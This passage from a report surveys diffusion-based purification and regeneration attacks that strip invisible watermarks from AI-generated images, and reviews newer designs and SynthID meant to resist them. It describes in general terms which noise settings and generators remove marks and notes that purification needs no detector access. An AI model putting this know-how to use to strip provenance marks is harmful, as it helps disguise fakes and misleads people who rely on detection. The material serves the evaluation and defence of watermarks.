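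The weak result for DiffPure does not necessarily conflict with the 2023 findings. It is an average over many schemes, including recent ones whose designers trained them on much harsher distortions than those behind RivaGAN or DwtDct. The noise level also matters, and a setting that suits the removal of adversarial perturbations may be too gentle for watermarks. Image size is another likely factor, as a comparison across five image collections suggests:

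| Type of attack | Wrong bits, 299 × 299 images | Wrong bits, 2040 × 1300 images |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | 17.2% | 8.8% |
| Regeneration | 37.1% | 30.6% |

The figures are averages over the 24 post-hoc schemes that hide a string of bits. Random guessing would get 50% of the bits wrong. The first row is only a rough guide to DiffPure's performance because the other methods in the purification group don't use diffusion.

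Abud and colleagues attribute the effect of image size to the detectors, most of which shrink a large image before reading it and so average out the fine changes made by an attack. This weakens regeneration less because it replaces the image's content instead of altering it pixel by pixel. The 2023 test images were smaller than any of these, so the results may overstate how well purification works on pictures of ordinary size.

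The new generators also make image quality harder to judge. After FLUX regeneration, the picture scores as greatly changed on measures that compare it with the original, but it scores among the best in the benchmark on measures that use only the attacked picture, sometimes above the watermarked original.

*WARP* also complicates the idea that a watermark's perturbation budget determines its robustness. StegaStamp was still the most robust post-hoc scheme overall, and it also changed images the most. But InvisMark, a 2024 scheme, was competitive even though its mark was far fainter than RivaGAN's, with a PSNR of about 50 decibels. These rankings average over all the attacks, so they don't show whether a mark that faint can survive regeneration.

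Two in-generation schemes, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up best against regeneration. Like Tree-Ring, they put their signal in the random noise from which the model starts. Stable Signature is also an in-generation scheme, but *WAVES* found almost nothing left of it after one pass, so Abud and colleagues are too broad in concluding that only in-generation watermarks reliably survive such attacks. Putting the mark in the starting noise, where it affects the composition of the whole picture, seems to help, though Tree-Ring's losses show that it doesn't guarantee survival.

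### Detecting a mark and recovering its message

Many watermarks carry a message, such as a number that identifies the user who generated the image. Recovering the whole message is a stricter test than detecting the mark. A detector needs 69 matching bits to detect a 100-bit mark at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but it needs all 100 to recover the message, unless the scheme includes error correction.

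If an attack leaves each bit of a 100-bit message with a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 90 bits will match and detection is practically certain. The chance that all 100 are right, however, is about one in 38,000. A study could therefore truthfully report that the attack destroys almost every message, even though the detector still recognizes almost every image.

*WAVES* includes a test of intermediate difficulty in which the detector must identify which of a million users an image's watermark belongs to. After one diffusion pass, the detector identified the right user for 77% of StegaStamp images and detected the watermark in 94%. For Tree-Ring, the figures were 26% and 61%.

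This distinction matters for three papers that report almost total loss of StegaStamp and VINE messages after diffusion-based editing. VINE is a scheme designed to survive AI editing. The three papers are not independent of one another, because all come from Xidian University in China and share two authors. None gives figures reliable enough to compare with the benchmarks.

The most recent paper, *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), states that its numerical results are "hypothetical", so its tables contain no measurements. It adds that using hypothetical results "follows the instruction to include hypothetical tables" and mentions watermarking approaches "emphasized in the prompt", which suggests that a language model wrote at least part of it.

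Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Vanishing Watermarks*, report results for 500 photographs and promise to release their code. They write that only 7.4% of StegaStamp's bits were correct after regeneration and call this chance level, but chance is 50%. If 7.4% of the bits were correct, reversing every bit would recover 92.6% of the message. The figure would make more sense as the share of messages recovered in full, but the paper doesn't describe it that way.

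In tests on 1,000 images, Fu, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Image Editing*, measured success rates of 4% for StegaStamp and 12% for VINE in recovering whole messages. Their image quality figures are hard to believe. They report a PSNR of 40.5 decibels after regeneration at t = 0.5, whereas Saberi and colleagues measured about 26 at t = 0.2, and Shamshad and colleagues measured a fall from 26 to 22 at about half that noise level. The table in *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* also gives 45.7 decibels for unattacked images, but the PSNR of an image compared with itself is infinite.

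## How watermark designers responded

The Maryland preprint started a public dispute in October 2023, partly among colleagues. Soheil Feizi, a Maryland professor who co-wrote it, told *Wired* that he and his co-authors had broken every AI watermark. He said of watermarks that change an image only slightly, "There's no hope." TRAILS's reprint of the article on a University of Maryland site, *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, also quotes the preprint's milder conclusion that designing a robust watermark is "challenging but not necessarily impossible".

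The milder version fits the evidence better. StegaStamp and Tree-Ring watermarks remained mostly detectable after purification at t = 0.2, so "all of them" is true only if one counts the separate attack on high-budget watermarks. Neither the theorem nor the experiments establish "no hope", because the minimum detection error that the theorem guarantees is small at that setting, and the experiments tested only existing detectors.

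Yuxin Wen and Tom Goldstein, two of Tree-Ring's designers, did not dispute the results. Wen said that how damaging they are depends on what people had hoped watermarking would do. Goldstein called watermarking a form of harm reduction that can catch low-level fakery even if sophisticated actors evade it. Hany Farid of UC Berkeley said that nobody thinks watermarking will be enough on its own, but that robust watermarks can work in combination with other tools.

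Goldstein's argument holds only if most people won't go to the trouble of removing a watermark. TRAILS also quotes Bars Juhasz, the cofounder of a company that helps people evade AI detectors, who said that such companies could already offer quick watermark removal. Juhasz had a commercial reason to say so, but if removal becomes a cheap service, people with little technical skill can evade detection too.

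Since the attack was published, designers have tried training watermarks to survive generative editing, embedding them in the generator's latent space or starting noise, and using small features of the scene as the mark instead of faint patterns.

### Training on generative edits

The designers of MBRS made its watermark survive JPEG compression by compressing images during training. The same method can work for generative editing if the generative model is fast enough to run during training. Shilin Lu and colleagues designed VINE, which they presented at ICLR in 2025, to survive edits by diffusion models. *WaTeRFlow* (Jeong, In and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder case, in which someone turns a watermarked picture into a video and the owner has to find the watermark in the frames.

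One watermark design is trained with two generative models between the network that writes the mark and the network that reads it. One model edits the marked picture according to a text instruction. The other makes a short video from the picture, and a motion estimator then realigns each frame with the first. The reading network tries to recover a 100-bit message from the results, and training adjusts both the writing and reading networks to reduce errors.

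In one test, Jeong and colleagues regenerated watermarked images at timestep 150, made videos from them with a different video model, and counted how many bits the reading network decoded correctly. TrustMark, the third scheme in the table, is designed for changes in resolution.

| Scheme | Bits correct after video | Bits correct after regeneration and video |
|---|---|---|
| WaTeRFlow | 85.0% | 82.0% |
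| VINE | 73.9% | 71.8% |
| TrustMark | 73.8% | 53.5% |

Regeneration lowered WaTeRFlow's bit accuracy by three percentage points and VINE's by two, while TrustMark's fell almost to the 50% expected by chance. WaTeRFlow's training included editing and video but no regeneration attack as such, so its robustness seems to have carried over to regeneration. The video step caused most of the errors in WaTeRFlow and VINE, which both had over 99.8% of bits correct in the marked pictures themselves. VINE's average is not far above the 69 matching bits that the threshold in *WARP* would require, which leaves little margin in any single frame.

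The training also made the mark stronger. When Jeong and colleagues left out the generative models and the two loss terms they had added, the networks learned an extremely faint mark, with a PSNR of 52.7 decibels, and recovered only 55% of the bits from the frames. With the models and loss terms included, the PSNR was about 38 decibels, so the mark changed the pixel values roughly five times as much.

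The watermark from Jeong and colleagues has a low perturbation budget by the standards of 2023. It typically changes pixel values by about 3 levels out of 255, about as much as DwtDctSvd, which purification defeated. This is some evidence against the claim of "no hope", though Jeong and colleagues write that adversarial removal of their mark needs further discussion.

### Marking the latent image

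*BiSLW* (Pandit, 2026) adds the mark to the finished latent image, just before the generator decodes it into pixels. A cosine transform separates the latent image into low frequencies, which carry the coarse layout, and high frequencies, which carry texture. Small networks write the same message into both, more strongly into the low frequencies. The detector converts the picture back to latent space, extracts the message from each frequency band and averages the two results.

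BiSLW's training includes regeneration alongside JPEG compression, blur, noise and cropping. The 2023 experiments did not settle whether training could recover the watermark traces that remain after purification. Pandit's results suggest that it can, at least when the network that writes the watermark is trained too. With 32-bit messages, bit accuracy was 96% after regeneration at timestep 250 and 92% at timestep 500. Timestep 500 probably adds more noise than an attacker could use, because the 2023 latent attack at t = 0.5 drastically changed most of its sample images.

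The comparisons with older schemes are less convincing. Pandit reports a bit accuracy of 88% for Tree-Ring, but Wen and colleagues designed Tree-Ring to embed a ring pattern, not a string of bits. Pandit also reports only a moderate loss for Stable Signature under regeneration, whereas *WAVES* found that one pass removed almost all of the watermark. It is also unclear whether using two frequency bands helps against regeneration, because the experiment that compares one band with two applies a sequence of ordinary distortions. Accuracy in that experiment was 93% with both bands and 88% or 90% with one.

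In *CLaW*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) mark the latent image slightly earlier, during the last tenth of the denoising steps. By then the model has settled the composition, and few steps remain that could disturb the mark. A network trained in advance turns a 48-bit message into a small change to the latent values. As the image forms, the system strengthens the mark if the reading network cannot recover the message confidently enough. The finished mark is faint, with a PSNR of about 41 decibels, and reading it takes about a hundredth of a second because the detector does not need to run the generator backwards.

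Song and colleagues did not include regeneration in training, but they tested it at a strength of 0.15 on images from two recent generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They report the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed marks and false alarms.

| Scheme | Where the mark goes | F1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | F1, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaussMarker | Starting noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
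| Gaussian Shading | Starting noise | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| WIND | Starting noise | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| CLaW | Late latent image | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| SFW | Starting noise | 0.974 | 0.040 |
| RivaGAN | Finished picture | 0.788 | 0.710 |
| RingID | Starting noise | 0.788 | 0.000 |
| PRC | Starting noise | 0.745 | 0.000 |

CLaW's scores match those of a detector that catches 95% of marked images with no false alarms. Three of the schemes that mark the starting noise did better than CLaW on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and two of those three also did better on FLUX.1.

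### Marking the starting noise

The table shows that putting a watermark in the starting noise does not guarantee that it will survive regeneration. RingID, PRC and SFW all put their marks there, as Tree-Ring does. Their detectors worked nearly perfectly on unattacked FLUX.1 images but failed almost completely after regeneration.

Watermarks in the starting noise can also be vulnerable to much simpler changes that don't require a diffusion model. When Song and colleagues cropped images to 80% and resized them, the F1 scores of Gaussian Shading and GaussMarker fell from 1 to 0, while CLaW's stayed above 0.99. The Gaussian Shading and GaussMarker detectors can't estimate the starting noise properly unless the image lines up with the original, and cropping shifts it out of position.

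Marks in the starting noise can carry a lot of information when they work. Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication*, use them to store nearly everything needed to recreate the picture. Their message contains the compressed text prompt, the random seed and a cryptographic tag that only someone with the sender's key can produce. The verifier estimates the starting noise, reads the message, checks the tag and runs the generator again. With the same model and settings, this produces an exact copy of the original, which the verifier can compare with the picture being checked.

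This is a demanding test of robustness, because the tag check fails if any bit of the recovered message is wrong. Qiu and colleagues regenerated 100 images from each of two prompt collections at timestep 60 and tried three ways of embedding the message:

| Embedding scheme | Complete messages recovered, short prompts | Complete messages recovered, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PRC | 99% | 97% |
| Gaussian Shading | 98% | 74% |
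| T2SMark | 100% | 99% |

Gaussian Shading probably performs worse with long prompts because it protects a message by repeating each bit and taking a majority vote. The long prompts take up about five times as many bits on average, which leaves room for fewer repeats. The verifier recovered between 64% and 76% of messages even after OpenAI's GPT Image edited part of the picture as instructed.

SHIFT, a removal method published in March 2026, nevertheless defeated nine diffusion-based watermarks in 95% to 100% of cases.

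### Features instead of faint patterns

A denoiser removes faint patterns and keeps what looks like part of the scene, so another option is to make the watermark part of the scene. *FeatMark* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this to trace fakes made by someone who has trained an image generator on a particular person's photographs, a narrower problem than labelling AI images in general.

FeatMark edits a small, plausible feature, such as a beard, into private copies of the owner's photographs. The published photographs look like the originals but contain a faint perturbation that leads a generator trained on them to learn the feature. The generator's fakes tend to show the feature, and a private network checks for it.

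On one collection of face photographs, Li and colleagues report that their watermark reader had a bit accuracy of 0.98 for fakes that should carry the mark and 0.03 for those that should not. They trained the reader to output the owner's message for marked images and that message with every bit flipped for clean ones, so its output in effect shows whether an image is marked. An unmarked image should therefore score near 0, whereas most schemes would give 0.5.

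Standard regeneration attacks lowered the score by only 0.01 or 0.02. Li and colleagues also designed four attacks specifically against FeatMark. Two of them, editing the feature away and training the generator to evade the watermark reader, lowered the score by at most 0.09. The other two were regeneration attacks, one guided by the reader's output. Except in tests on cropped images, these lowered the score by 0.20 to 0.32, to roughly 0.66 to 0.79. That is still far above the scores of unmarked fakes, but the drop is large enough that the abstract's "virtually impervious" is too strong.

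Cropping is a problem here too, because it can cut out the feature. Scores fell to about 0.3 on two of the three image collections after a crop that kept 90% of the picture. Ordinary users face a more serious difficulty, because many of their photographs are already online without protection. Li and colleagues found that when the person making the fakes had four protected photographs and six or more unprotected ones, the scores of marked and unmarked fakes were too close to tell apart.

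### Why the claims are hard to compare

Most of these papers report that a watermark survives regeneration, but the attacks differ greatly in strength. The 2023 setting of t = 0.2 is about step 200 of 1,000. The third column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the standard deviation of the added noise divided by the factor that shrinks the image. The calculation assumes the 2023 paper's plotted noise schedule for the first row and Stable Diffusion's usual schedule for the rest.

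| Work | Timestep | Noise relative to image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saberi and colleagues | 200 | 0.68 | AUROC of 0.54–0.65 for low-budget marks |
| Qiu and colleagues | 60 | 0.25 | 74–100% of complete messages |
| Jeong and colleagues | 150 | 0.45 | 82% of bits, after a further video step |
| Pandit | 250 | 0.69 | 96% of bits |
| Pandit | 500 | 1.6 | 92% of bits |

By this measure, the same mark is about six and a half times as strong relative to the noise at timestep 60 as at timestep 500. A scheme that passes the test in the reversible watermarking paper might therefore fail most of Pandit's tests.

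The first row is only roughly comparable with the others because Saberi and colleagues added noise to pixels in their main experiment, while Qiu and colleagues and Pandit add it in latent space. A ratio of 0.68 in one space may not do the same damage as 0.69 in the other. CLaW's strength of 0.15 cannot be placed in the table because the generators in that test mix image and noise using a different formula.

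Several papers test RivaGAN, which allows a rough comparison of their results. Zhao and colleagues removed more than 99% of its marks. Li and colleagues used Zhao's diffusion attack at a setting labelled 60 and found that RivaGAN's bit accuracy fell by 0.45, which is close to a total loss. But Song and colleagues found that RivaGAN kept 91% of its bits on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 88% on FLUX.1. Either Song's attack was much milder or something else about the images helped RivaGAN, and in both cases CLaW's good result is weaker evidence than it looks.

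The measures of success also differ. If BiSLW's errors at timestep 500 were independent, a detector with 92% bit accuracy would recognize about 99% of marked images at a 0.1% false positive rate, but only about 7% of the 32-bit messages would be recovered without error. BiSLW would have failed badly at that setting by the standard of Qiu and colleagues.

Designers can reply that a watermark need not survive an attack that ruins the picture. Qiu and colleagues therefore chose a regeneration setting meant to keep the picture's content, and class the attack at that setting as a "permissible distortion". Li and colleagues make a similar point about an attack that adds noise and then upscales the picture. The attack lowered FeatMark's scores by 0.2 to 0.3, but mostly where it also visibly damaged the picture.

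The objection that the attack changes image details is fair at timestep 500, but weaker against attacks that use newer generators. In *WARP*, regeneration with FLUX removed most post-hoc watermarks and left images that scored well on quality when judged without the originals. Someone who only wants a convincing fake may not care that details differ from an original nobody else has seen.

### The watermark Google uses

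*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermarking scheme that Google DeepMind built for everyday use, unlike the research designs above. By October 2025, Google had applied it to more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID-Image is a post-hoc scheme, so the same system works with any generator. This limits how strong the mark can be, because teams that build image generators compete on quality and will not accept a watermark that makes their pictures look worse. Gowal and colleagues therefore relied heavily on human viewers to check that the mark stayed invisible, and chose difficult images for the test.

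SynthID's designers distinguish robustness, the ability to survive everyday changes such as compression and resizing, from security against people who try to remove or forge the mark. For robustness, they chose the range of each change by hand, partly by asking when a picture would look heavily tampered with. They report better quality and robustness than other post-hoc schemes across many such changes. These results are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, and do not directly measure the version in Google's own products.

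They acknowledge that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and aim to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. Goldstein took a similar position in 2023, as did Google DeepMind, which described SynthID as neither foolproof nor perfect when it announced the tool that August.

Restricting access to the detector provides some protection. Google has opened its verification service only to trusted testers, and Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how often anyone can query a detector. Such limits would hinder attackers who work by trial and error, like the teams in the NeurIPS contest. They would not prevent diffusion purification, which doesn't use the detector, but an attacker without access cannot easily check whether the watermark is gone.
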